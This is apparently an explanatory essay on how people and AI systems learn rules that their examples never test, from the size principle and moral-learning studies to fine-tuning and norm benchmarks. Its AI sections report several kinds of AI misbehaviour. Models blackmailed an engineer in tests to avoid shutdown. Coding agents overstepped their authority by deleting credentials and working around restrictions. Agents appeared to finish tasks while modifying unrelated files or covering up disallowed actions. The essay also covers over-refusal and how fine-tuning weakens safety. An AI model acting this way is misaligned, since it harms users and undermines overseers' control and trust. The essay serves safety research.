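Here $\text{size}(h)$ is the number of things the hypothesis covers. If any example falls outside the hypothesis, the probability is zero. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, gives the example of a friend who picks one of several dice, each with 6 to 10 sides, and rolls it 12 times. Every roll is below 6. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but the six-sided die was about 460 times as likely to do so as the ten-sided one.

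Suppose a town has 20 places, 4 of them on railway land, and a guide shows a new courier places picked at random from those that couriers may enter. On each pick, a place outside railway land has a 1 in 20 chance of being chosen if everything is permitted, and a 1 in 16 chance if only railway land is off limits. Each such place shown multiplies the odds of a railway ban by 1.25, and 14 of them multiply the odds by about 23. This is the same calculation as for the Boltzmann-rational courier with $\beta$ at zero, which makes every permitted option equally likely. The tour can also show that the towpath is legal, because if the ban is real, the guide has about a 59% chance of including it at least once in 14 picks.

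On ordinary deliveries, unlike on a tour, the courier takes the street to save time, so each trip multiplies the odds of a yard ban by only 1.0003. A learner that mistook a year of 240 deliveries for random picks from the permitted places would multiply the odds of a railway ban by more than $10^{23}$. It would favour a ban on everything except the street even more strongly, since that hypothesis permits only one place. The size principle therefore works only if the rule, rather than an unrelated purpose such as saving time, determines which examples the learner could have seen.

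Even young children pay some attention to how an example came about. Partington and colleagues describe an experiment by Kushnir and colleagues (2010) in which someone took blue flowers from a box that held mostly red circles. Children aged three and four could infer that the person preferred blue flowers. The inference depended on what else was in the box, much as we can learn more from a courier's choice of street when a faster route is available.

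### Learning from a single violation

Many moral rules forbid causing something but not allowing it to happen. Suppose a dispatcher tells off a courier who opened a garden gate and let the dog out. The rule might forbid only opening the gate, or it might also forbid walking past a gate that is already open. Psychologists call the narrower rule act-based and the wider one consequence-based.

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argued that the size principle could explain how people learn to distinguish causing an outcome from failing to prevent it. According to the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), participants saw examples of rule violations in which someone caused a certain outcome. They extended the rule to new actions and outcomes of the same form. They applied it to people who merely failed to prevent the outcome only if the examples had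 included such failures.

The argument is that a consequence-based rule covers everything an act-based rule covers and more, so some of the examples should have been omissions if the wider rule were in force. When examples show permitted behaviour, the size principle makes a learner more cautious, because it favours the narrowest set of permissions that fits them. These examples were violations, so it favours the narrowest prohibition instead and makes the learner less cautious. Suppose a town has ten private places, five of them gardens, and a courier receives four reprimands, all for entering gardens. If reprimands are a random sample of the forbidden places, they favour a rule about gardens over a rule about private land by $2^4$, or 16 to 1. This gives the courier a reason to think that the yard, which is private but not a garden, is open.

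A single example provides little evidence of this kind. If half the violations of the wider rule were acts, one act would only double the odds of the narrower rule. Yet Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that participants in the 2016 study inferred an act-based rule from just one violation. Participants must therefore have expected act-based rules from the start, either because people are born with that expectation or because they learn it from other rules.

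Ayars and Nichols favour the second explanation and call the expectation an overhypothesis. The term comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman and means a belief about what kinds of hypotheses tend to be true. For example, someone who has opened many bags of marbles and found that each held marbles of only one colour needs to see just one marble from a new bag to guess the colour of the rest.

Researchers tested whether the rules people have already learned affect how they interpret a new one. In one study, some participants learned three rules against producing an outcome, while others learned three rules against allowing one. The second group was more likely to think that a new rule also prohibited allowing an outcome. In another study, learning three consequence-based rules had a larger effect than learning one. In the last study, participants who had read about laws that punished people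 even for accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents too.

A standard formula for learning from repeated cases gives effects in the same direction. If a learner starts with no view about what share of rules are consequence-based and then meets $k$ rules that all are, the next rule has a $(k+1)/(k+2)$ probability of being consequence-based. This probability is 67% after one such rule and 80% after three, but 20% after three act-based rules.

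An overhypothesis can also give a courier reason to read the garden ban as a rule about private land. If the courier has learned that bans on a car park and a building site depended on who owned the land, they will expect the garden ban to depend on ownership too, and so the yard to be off limits.

### Ribbons on an island

A later experiment by Partington and colleagues tested the size principle more directly by varying the population from which the violations came. They showed 480 adults an island of about 100 inhabitants. In most versions, two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, lived there together. About 35% of each group wore ribbons. A video then highlighted four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, with the words "This is against the rule." Participants had to decide whether ribbons were also against the rule for the other group.

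Under a rule that covered everyone, four violations from the sampled group alone would be a striking coincidence if that group made up 20% of the island, but not very surprising if it made up 80%. The table compares the share of people who applied the rule to the other group with the predictions of a model that starts with no preference between the two rules. The children were aged five to eight.

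| Sampled group's share of the island | Unbiased model | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |

Adults responded to group size as predicted. Of the 120 children, the seven- and eight-year-olds did too, but the five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone regardless of the proportions. Adults and children extended the rule to the other group far more often than the model did. Partington and colleagues suggest that people may start with an overhypothesis that norms apply broadly unless they learn otherwise.

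A fixed preference for broad rules would explain the higher rates but not the weak response to group size. Whatever the starting preference, the odds of applying the rule to the other group should have fallen by a factor of $4^4$, or 256, when the sampled group's share of the island's population fell from 80% to 20%. Among adults, they fell by a factor of about 2.4. Some participants may have doubted that the four violators in the video were picked at random, and others may not have thought about the proportions. The experiment supports the claim that people are sensitive to sampling, but much less so than the formula predicts.

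All these participants saw behaviour that someone had labelled as a violation. Other studies, which Partington and colleagues review, come closer to learning from demonstrations alone. Roberts and colleagues told children that Hibbles eat red berries and Glerks eat purple ones. Most children between 3 and 12 then said it was "not okay" for a Glerk to eat red berries, although nobody had mentioned a rule or described a violation. The youngest were especially likely to say so. A learner with this tendency would forbid the railway yard, but also the towpath, since couriers use neither.

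### What people assume about acts that no rule mentions

Every set of rules leaves some acts unmentioned, and a learner needs a default for them. Philosophers call this default a closure principle. The natural liberty principle permits whatever the rules do not forbid, while the residual prohibition principle forbids whatever they do not permit. The legal scholar John Mikhail discusses both in work on the structure of moral judgement.

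Nichols and the philosopher Gerald Gaus proposed that people decide whether actions not covered by the rules are allowed by thinking about how a helpful teacher would explain those rules. A teacher would list the few prohibitions if most actions were allowed, and the few permissions if most were forbidden. In *Unspoken Rules* (2018), they report that participants trained on prohibitions inferred that other actions were allowed (natural liberty), while those trained on permissions inferred that other actions were forbidden (residual prohibition).

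In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 80 adults and added 40 who read about obligations. Participants read about a farm with four barns and a rule book for mice with only two rules, one about the red barn and one about the yellow. They then rated, from 1 to 6, how permitted and how forbidden it was for a mouse to visit the green barn.

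| Rules about the red and yellow barns | Green barn permitted | Green barn forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Mice must not visit them | 5.74 | 1.52 |
| Mice are allowed to visit them | 1.93 | 5.02 |
| Mice must visit them | 4.02 | 2.68 |

Adults strongly inferred natural liberty (whatever is not forbidden is allowed) after two prohibitions, and the reverse (whatever is not allowed is forbidden) after two permissions. After obligations, they leaned less strongly towards natural liberty, and the permission rating was not reliably above the middle of the scale.

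Stegall and colleagues also told the story to 103 children aged four to six. Of those who heard two prohibitions, 25 out of 35 said it was okay to go into the green barn, and older children were more likely to say so. Of those who heard two permissions, 23 out of 34 said it was not okay, a result just short of statistical significance. The children differed from adults on obligations. When the mice had to visit the red and yellow barns, 23 out of 33 children said that visiting the green one was not okay.

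A person who assumes residual prohibition is like the cautious learner in Gold's model, who starts with a narrow set of permissions and widens it as new examples arrive. Someone who assumes natural liberty starts by guessing that actions are permitted. Seeing only lawful behaviour can't correct that guess when it is wrong, so they need to learn about each prohibition in some other way.

A courier's deliveries are more like a list of permissions than a list of prohibitions. But readers in the experiment knew that the list was complete because the rule book had exactly two rules, whereas a delivery record doesn't indicate that it covers everything permitted. Neither default distinguishes the yard from the towpath, because residual prohibition forbids both and natural liberty permits both.

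In *Unspoken Rules*, participants who learned one prohibition and one permission still tended to infer natural liberty as the default, though less so when the unmentioned act could be harmful. Someone who reasons this way might well classify both places correctly, permitting the towpath and hesitating over the yard, but only because they already know that trains are dangerous.

### The debate over innate moral rules

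Mikhail and the philosopher Susan Dwyer argue that some of this knowledge is innate, following the linguist Noam Chomsky's "poverty of the stimulus" argument about grammar. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Elements of Moral Cognition*, Mikhail first tries to account for common intuitions by describing the system of moral knowledge that a mature person has. That system distinguishes reasonable from unreasonable risks, for example, and intended harm from harm that is merely foreseen. Adults seldom teach such distinctions. According to Partington and colleagues, an analysis of recorded conversations found that parents rarely give young children explicit moral instruction, and that when they do, it is usually a simple "no!" or "don't!" Nativists conclude that much of the structure must be innate, perhaps including a default of natural liberty.

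Empiricists reply that children have more evidence than this argument assumes. In *Rational rules*, Nichols uses general-purpose statistical learning to explain how people acquire act-based rules, the expectation that new rules will also be act-based, and the principle of liberty. On this view, children can learn both from hearing "don't!" and from the kinds of cases in which nobody says it. The philosopher Kim Sterelny adds that adults help by organising children's learning environment, and finds no persuasive version of the poverty argument for morality.

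Gold's theorem shows that a learner without negative examples needs some restriction on the languages it considers, or some assumption about how the teacher picks sentences. This doesn't settle the dispute. Either could be innate, but a restriction could also come from experience with other rules, as the overhypothesis studies suggest. Children who learn moral rules also hear "no!", a kind of evidence that Gold's theorem excludes.

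Nativists can answer that statistical models assume too much from the start. The size principle helps a learner choose between an act-based and a consequence-based rule only if the learner can already represent acts, omissions, intentions and prohibitions. Showing that children could learn the right rule by statistics also does not show that they do. Rules about ribbons and barns are also far simpler than the principles that most interest nativists, such as self-defence or the duty to rescue.

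May is sympathetic to the empiricist account but thinks it needs additions. Many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as failing to repay a debt or forgetting a birthday, so a theory of moral learning must explain wide rules as well as narrow ones. People also change their rules when they notice inconsistencies. May suggests that many Americans came to accept gay people in general after someone they loved came out, and this kind of change looks quite different from estimating a rule's scope from examples.

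*Learning social rules* makes a related objection. Reading a rule narrowly makes sense if the rule is arbitrary, but people can also ask what a rule is for and extend it to other cases where the same purpose applies. They could learn a prohibition this way even if demonstrators never came near violating it. If the ban on crossing the tracks exists to keep people away from trains, it should also cover walking through a railway tunnel, even if no courier has ever had a reason to enter one. However, the learner must guess the purpose correctly, and compliant behaviour may fit several purposes equally well.

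The experiments can't show how people acquire such assumptions, because even the youngest participants had years of experience with rules. Four-year-olds already understood "okay", "not okay" and "have to". The overhypothesis studies show that a few examples can shift participants' expectations about the next rule, but those expectations could still have an innate starting point. Culture may also matter. Stegall and colleagues note that adults in the United States may infer liberty from obligations because they value individual choice, and that adults in societies with stricter norms might infer the opposite.

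In the ribbon and barn experiments, the experimenters also told participants that a rule existed. They could match the courier's case more closely by showing participants only a traveller who always takes the quickest route through an invented town, then asking which of two unused places was forbidden. Both places would have unfamiliar names, so that nobody could rely on what they knew about railways and canals.

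## What language models learn from examples that never approach a rule

The people in the ribbon and barn experiments already knew a great deal about rules, and so does a language model before anyone shows it a demonstration. Its developers first train it to predict an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining. In that text people state rules, break them, get caught and argue about the punishment. Demonstrations come afterwards, in supervised fine-tuning. Each one pairs a request $x$ with a good answer $y$, and training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

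$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta\big(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,t-1}\big),$$

where $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token (a word or part of a word) of answer $i$. This is behaviour cloning on text.

Suppose a delivery firm fine-tunes a model on thousands of good replies to couriers' questions, none of which mentions the railway yard. The training loss then contains no term about the yard. But fine-tuning usually changes the pretrained network only slightly, so the model will probably still tell a courier to keep out. That answer comes from the pretraining text, so it is no evidence that the firm's examples taught the rule. It also doesn't show that the same model, when steering a delivery robot, would stay out of the yard if crossing it were quicker. Researchers therefore have to measure separately whether a model knows a rule and whether the model follows it.

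### Fine-tuning with and without refusals

The rule against assisting with harm doesn't affect a demonstration in which an assistant answers a harmless request, but it binds when someone asks for help with a crime and the assistant declines. We can therefore see what binding examples add by comparing models fine-tuned only on helpful answers with models whose training data also include some refusals.

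*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) found clear safety weaknesses in open models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Adding a small set of carefully designed safety examples made the models much safer, but adding too many made them refuse harmless requests as well, a fault that later work calls over-refusal.

A follow-up, *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024), applied the same method to two newer models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The fewer safe responses the training data contained, the more harmful answers the models gave. The paper also tested a second method that uses harmful prompts but no example refusals, and 100 such prompts were enough to make harmful answers rare. Under both methods, over-refusal was slight early in training and grew as the models became safer, so the example refusals were not its cause.

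### Why harmless examples can weaken a rule

A month of ordinary deliveries barely changes an observer's opinion of the yard, but harmless examples can make a language model less safe. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) fine-tuned two models that already refused harmful requests, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Safety declined in both models, and poorly chosen training settings could make the decline worse. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, safety declined more for some categories of harm than for others, possibly because the original safety training had covered them unevenly.

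Later work has looked for the cause. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that some harmless examples damage a model's safety far more than others. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies when a model that learns to comply with more harmless requests also complies with more harmful ones.

A toy model with two parameters shows how this can happen. Let $h$ measure how harmful a request looks, from 0 to 1, and let the log-odds that the model complies be

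$$z = a + b\,h.$$

Here $a$ is the model's general tendency to comply, and $b$, which is negative, is its sensitivity to harm. In a harmless example $h$ is 0, so $b$ drops out of the formula, much as a slack rule drops out of the KKT conditions. Training on harmless examples therefore raises $a$ but does not change $b$. The table gives the chance of compliance for an ordinary request ($h=0$), an innocent one that sounds alarming, such as how to kill a frozen computer process ($h=0.3$), and a harmful one ($h=1$).

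| Stage of training | $a$ | $b$ | Ordinary | Alarming but innocent | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3 | −7 | 95% | 71% | 2% |
| After helpful examples only | 6 | −7 | 99.8% | 98% | 27% |
| After helpful examples and some refusals | 6 | −12 | 99.8% | 92% | 0.2% |
| After far too many refusals | 6 | −24 | 99.8% | 23% | almost 0% |

The helpful examples raise a quantity that harmful and harmless requests share, and the old value of $b$ is no longer large enough to offset it, even though none of the examples contradicts the rule. Refusals would hardly weaken in a category of harm for which $b$ had been −12 from the start, which fits the uneven damage in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The last row reproduces over-refusal, and it would look the same whether example refusals or another method had pushed $b$ that far. Real networks have billions of parameters and may not behave like this,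 but the toy model suggests keeping some refusals in any later fine-tuning and monitoring the middle column.

### Rules that nobody stated in the task

Refusing a harmful request is a fairly simple test, because the request signals that a rule applies. An agent that carries out tasks often has to notice this for itself. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability in 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. A model sees a first-person view and receives an ordinary goal, such as getting to a place across the road. It can reach the goal by following the relevant norm (using the crossing) or by breaking it, and the instructions don't mention the norm.

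GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and kept the norm in 24.7%. They kept it in 43.9% when the instructions named a broad category, such as traffic rules, and in 63.8% when the instructions stated the rule itself, so they still broke a stated rule in more than a third of trials. Stating the rule reduced failures to recognise the norm from 47.3% of all trials to 12.5%, but the models sacrificed the norm for the goal, or the goal for the norm, in 21.9% of trials, up from 6.8%.

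Zhao and colleagues then gave Gemini 3 Pro several other kinds of help.

| Extra information | Goal reached | Norm kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% |
| Five general norms retrieved from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% |
| The broad category of norm | 78.9% | 43.5% |
| A description of the relevant facts in the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| The rule itself | 74.9% | 70.4% |

The description of the scene worked almost as well as the rule, even though it stated no norm. Gemini must already have learned the rule in earlier training and failed to connect it with the scene. But the description was a strong hint, because it singled out the facts that mattered. The database's poor result is harder to interpret, because nobody checked separately whether the five norms it supplied were relevant.

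Some of the lowest scores concern duties rather than prohibitions. Without a reminder, no model ever returned a shared object or washed a dish it had used, but an agent that stops once it has done what someone asked has not clearly done anything forbidden. Private rooms are a better parallel to the railway yard. The models stayed out of them in only 0.7% of trials, which rose to 71.3% when the instructions stated the rule.

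Similar failures occur in software work. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old file with the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A cautious agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Three of the four commercial and open-source agents they tested deleted the credentials.

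They built 500 harmless tasks of this kind, each in two versions that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the user had authorised. With Anthropic's Claude Code, removing that passage raised the share of runs with an unauthorised action from 0.0% to 17.1% on matched tasks. For every model they ran in several products, the increase was between 11.9 and 17.2 percentage points. A test that states the limits therefore measures whether an agent can follow a list, and an agent that is bad at inferring the limits can still get a perfect score.

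The software around the model mattered even more than the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had overstepping rates between 0.2% and 4.5% across models, while the three more permissive products ranged from 5.4% to 27.7%. These rates reflect both the model and its permissions, so a low rate may mean only that a person was there to refuse permission.

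Absolute scores in such tests also depend on how researchers choose the tasks. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, gave 16 models 205 simulated phone tasks with unstated requirements, such as not deleting the only copy of a file when the user wants to free up space. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. But they had kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so this figure is not an estimate of how often an assistant goes wrong in daily use. Many failures came from agents that acted before gathering relevant information, for instance by changing a setting without checking the user's calendar. The agents also had no way to ask the user a question.

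Ordinary measures of success can miss these failures. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that coding agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks while appearing to finish the job. The failures also happen outside simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged the practical impact to be minimal.

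### Teaching the reasons for a rule

One explanation for such lapses is that the safety demonstrations never came near the situations where agents now work. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reached this conclusion about Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Nearly all the harmlessness training for those models consisted of conversations in which the assistant had no tools, whereas in the tests it could act. Kutasov and colleagues think that where the safety training had a gap, the models fell back on what their pretraining text suggested an AI would do in a dramatic story. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

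They then compared several ways of filling the gap, mostly by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4. The tests covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They first tried the remedy that follows from constraint inference, which is to show the learner demonstrations in which the rule binds. They generated tens of thousands of dilemmas resembling the tests, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option.

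| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, right action with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the second row, every example showed an assistant resisting a temptation very like those in the tests, and the rate fell by only a third. The assistant's actions in the third row were just as correct, but its answers also explained them in terms of its values. (To obtain these answers, Kutasov and colleagues gave the model extra instructions while it wrote them, then removed the instructions before training.)

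The advice in the last row contained no temptation for the assistant. Instead, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant discussed what to do. Training on this advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much data resembling the tests, and the effect generalized further. Training on the dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's audit.

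The assistant is never tempted in the advice data, but the conversations are about the prohibition, so this result doesn't prove that a model can learn a prohibition from examples that never approach it. A comparable lesson for a courier would be explaining to a late colleague why nobody cuts through the yard, rather than walking along the street for a month. Written rules also accounted for much of the improvement. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left that step out, misbehaviour was 19%, not far below the 22% for no extra training.

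Training on text other than example conversations also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories in which AIs behave well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning, but the tasks in that stage were also aimed at harmlessness, so we can't tell from this result whether it would persist through fine-tuning on ordinary instructions.

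An experiment by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) separates the effect of documents from that of demonstrations more cleanly. They trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then fine-tuned them on demonstrations. Two models given identical demonstrations could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. The demonstrations were consistent with both sets of values, so the outcome depended on what the model had learned earlier, just as a conclusion about the yard depends on the prior when the deliveries can't settle it.

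It is still hard to predict how far such training will transfer. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey argues that researchers need to study models' inner workings partly to anticipate how training will shape their alignment. Some fixes carry over to new tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in audits lasting several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But public benchmarks already measured these failures, so the agents could tell whether a method was working. They could not do this for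 a prohibition that no one has thought to test.

### Rules that the training text could not supply

None of these experiments controls the pretraining text. Before fine-tuning, the models had already been trained on many texts containing rules about private rooms, passwords and blackmail, so their behaviour can't show what demonstrations alone would have taught them. Even Li, Wichers and colleagues varied only the documents they added to the models' existing training.

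*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gets round this by inventing the rule. A newcomer joins five to nine other agents in a simulated place, such as a café, where an arbitrary norm applies. The norm might forbid a marked zone, allow movement only on certain turns, or reserve doors for people with a particular shirt colour. The newcomer has 200 steps to pursue its own errands and watch the others. Anyone who breaks the norm gets a red X for one step. The newcomer then has to apply what it has learned to new errands, some in an unfamiliar layout. The shortest route for these errands always breaks the norm.

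The best language model finished its errand without a violation in 55.3% of these trials. Models sometimes corrected themselves after receiving a red X, but they made poor use of the other agents' behaviour, whether those agents kept the norm or were penalised for breaking it. Fine-tuning did little to improve this. The compliant agents were demonstrators in the sense used in constraint inference, and some of them presumably had to go out of their way to comply. Slack rules therefore can't fully explain the models' difficulty, since the models also neglected evidence that a constraint-inference program could have used.

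Models can also fail in the opposite direction. *Reading the Room* (2026) found that language models copy what others do without working out whether a norm requires it, and keep copying unnecessary behaviour even when they are penalised for it. Such a model would avoid the towpath as well as the yard.

*NormGym* removes prior knowledge of the particular norm but not of norms in general. Its newcomers already had the concepts of a queue, a reserved seat and a penalty, and they learned from what they saw during the episode, with no change to their parameters. They also saw violations marked as violations, examples the courier's deliveries never contain.

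## Asking demonstrators about situations they never faced

A delivery firm that wants to know about the railway yard could ask the courier, "If the street were closed and the yard gate were open, would you cut through?" This is a counterfactual query, a question about what a person would do or allow in a situation that did not occur. The yard ban doesn't affect the courier's route on an ordinary morning, but it would in this situation, because crossing the yard would save 5 minutes compared with the towpath. The firm can therefore ask about a slack prohibition without having to assign the courier a new task in which it binds.

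Suppose the firm asks whether couriers may enter the yard, and the courier answers correctly 95% of the time, whatever the truth is. The answer "no" is then 19 times as likely if the ban exists as if it doesn't, so it provides

$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.9 \text{ nats}$$

of evidence for the ban. With $\beta$ at 1 per minute, an ordinary trip by the street provides 0.000335 nats, so the answer is worth about 8,800 trips, or nearly 37 years of deliveries. Even an answer that is right only 60% of the time is worth about 1,200 trips.

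One answer may not be enough. If the firm initially gave the yard ban a 1% chance, a "no" raises that to only 16%. Asking again would help if the courier's errors were independent, but a courier who has misunderstood the rule will probably give the same wrong answer every time.

A question can also resolve ambiguities that would remain even after unlimited observation. A yard that the courier never uses may be prohibited, locked or unnoticed. In its question, the firm points out the gate and says it is open. If the courier accepts this and still refuses to use the yard, neither a lock nor an oversight can explain the refusal.

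### What each kind of question can settle

Asking a courier "What would you do?" elicits an imaginary demonstration. If the courier chooses the towpath, time is unlikely to be the only consideration, because a courier with a $\beta$ of 1 who cared only about time and was free to use the yard would choose it over the towpath 99.3% of the time. But a courier who detests railways would give the same answer as one who obeys a ban. The firm can ask about a 40-minute detour and then a ten-hour one, since nobody has to take them. As with real detours, though, each refusal to use the yard only lowers the upper bound on its value.

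Asking demonstrators "Is this allowed?" can separate a ban from a dislike, since a courier who detests the yard can still say that couriers may use it. But the answer describes a rule, and people don't always follow the rules they describe. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks language models separate questions about an observer who could report what someone did: whether reporting is right, whether people do report, and whether the model itself would. A courier might answer the equivalent questions about the yard with "it's forbidden", "most of us do it" and "only when I'm late", and all three answers could be true.

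Asking the courier "Why?" can show what the rule depends on. The courier's detour round the garden fits a rule about gardens and a rule about private land equally well. If the courier says "because it's private", the firm learns something about the yard, the car parks and every other private place, including those it has not thought to ask about. But people can obey a rule without knowing what it is for, and a wrong explanation would mislead the firm about all these places.

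### Why a preference does not show that an option is permitted

The last kind of question is which of two options a person prefers. Developers of language models use such comparisons widely. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons determine the reward of everything that can physically happen, provided people can compare any two stretches of behaviour, including a single step with doing nothing. If people compare only complete journeys from the usual starting points, some potential shaping remains possible and the rewards of places that no journey can reach stay undetermined.

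The theorem also relies on Boltzmann-distributed errors to show how far apart two options are. Suppose the courier compares the yard with the 20-minute towpath 100 times and chooses the towpath every time. By the rule of three, the courier would choose the yard at most 3% of the time, so with $\beta$ at 1 the yard is worth at most about −23.5. That bound is consistent with either a ban or a moderate dislike.

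A preference can also favour a forbidden option. A courier who has to choose between the garden and the yard may pick the garden, although both are off limits. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, address this by letting people reject everything on offer. Their model scores an option $y$ as

$$R(y) = \ln P(y) - \ln P(\text{neither}),$$

so a negative score means that people would sooner have neither. If the courier rejects both places 95 times in 100, picks the garden 4 times and the yard once, the garden scores −3.2 and the yard −4.6. In an experiment with film reviews, a program that used such scores to decide when to withhold an answer accepted 70% fewer unacceptable ones than a program that always returned the best of its candidates. But "unacceptable" here means below a standard that varies with the situation. A courier in a hurry might also reject the towpath, so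 the firm would still have to ask why.

In a study of medical answers from language models, a learner that saw only clinicians' choices between answers would have missed much of the harm that the clinicians recognised when they rated the answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 choices between pairs of answers, along with the clinicians' ratings. The most preferred model received a failing score for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 6.8% for Llama 3.3, which was near the bottom in preference. The models did not all answer the same questions, so these figures don't rank them by safety.

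According to *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), forced choices also fail to record whether the person was decided or torn. A courier who would never enter the yard produces the same data point as one who wavers before choosing the towpath.

### Asking about imagined behaviour

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) automated the search for informative questions. The paper illustrates the idea with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone diverts it towards one. Someone who cares only about how many people are harmed will usually agree with someone who objects to diverting harm onto others, such as when one track is empty. To tell them apart, a learner has to ask about the rare situation in which they disagree.

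Their method, ReQueST, first trains a model that can generate possible sequences of states and actions, using recordings of the environment. It also trains several networks to predict how a person would label each step: good, neutral or unsafe. It then constructs a sequence $\tau$ to show the person by maximising

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the sequence under the generative model, and $\lambda$ controls how realistic it has to be. The function $J$ measures how useful a label would be, and the program uses four versions of it in turn. One favours sequences about which the networks disagree, and another favours sequences unlike any that the person has labelled. A third looks for the highest predicted reward, to catch bad behaviour that the networks mistake for good. The last looks for the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of danger.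 The person labels the results, the networks train on the new labels, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied. Only then does an agent act on the learned rewards.

In one experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal in a square area that also contained a trap. During training it started in the lower left corner and rarely came near the trap in the upper right. In the final test it started in the upper right corner and had to get round the trap. ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. Two other learners could ask only about behaviour they had carried out during training. Neither learned about any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

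ReQueST's advantage depended on the change of starting point. When Reddy and colleagues tested the agents from the original corner, ReQueST did no better than the other learners and sometimes did worse. In a car-racing game, questions about situations with the lowest predicted reward helped most, because the car rarely left the road unless the program searched for ways to make it.

Simulated users answered all these questions, without mistakes. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the idea with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring a simulated arena with apples to collect and a cliff at its edge. They then spent 10 hours watching generated clips and drawing a curve to score each moment, with negative scores near the edge. The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning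 agent ate all three, but only after falling off the edge more than 900 times in training. Across the versions of the cliff task, ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls in training than standard reinforcement learning, and all the falls with ReQueST were contractors' mistakes.

Rahtz and colleagues also retrained the whole system without the recordings that contained a fall, and the agent's safety did not change significantly. So safe demonstrations, together with questions, were enough to teach the agent to avoid something that no demonstrator had done. But the contractors could see danger approaching and mark it down before the fall. Rahtz and colleagues point out that some dangers come without such warning. If a robot holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor, there is almost no intermediate stage between holding it safely and dropping it.

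### Learning constraints from rankings, labels and crowds

In other methods, people judge behaviour that has already taken place, usually in a simulator. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) assume that the learner knows the reward for the task and has to find hidden penalties. In one simulation, an object moved towards a goal past two forbidden regions, with penalties of 10 and 100. The program received 60 demonstrations in each of three groups, "good", "bad" and "very bad". It compared each demonstration with every one in the other two groups, so the 180 demonstrations produced 10,800 comparisons.

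The program correctly identified both regions, but the rankings alone did not show how much worse the second was. Its estimates improved after the expert added that the gap between bad and very bad was about four times the gap between good and bad.

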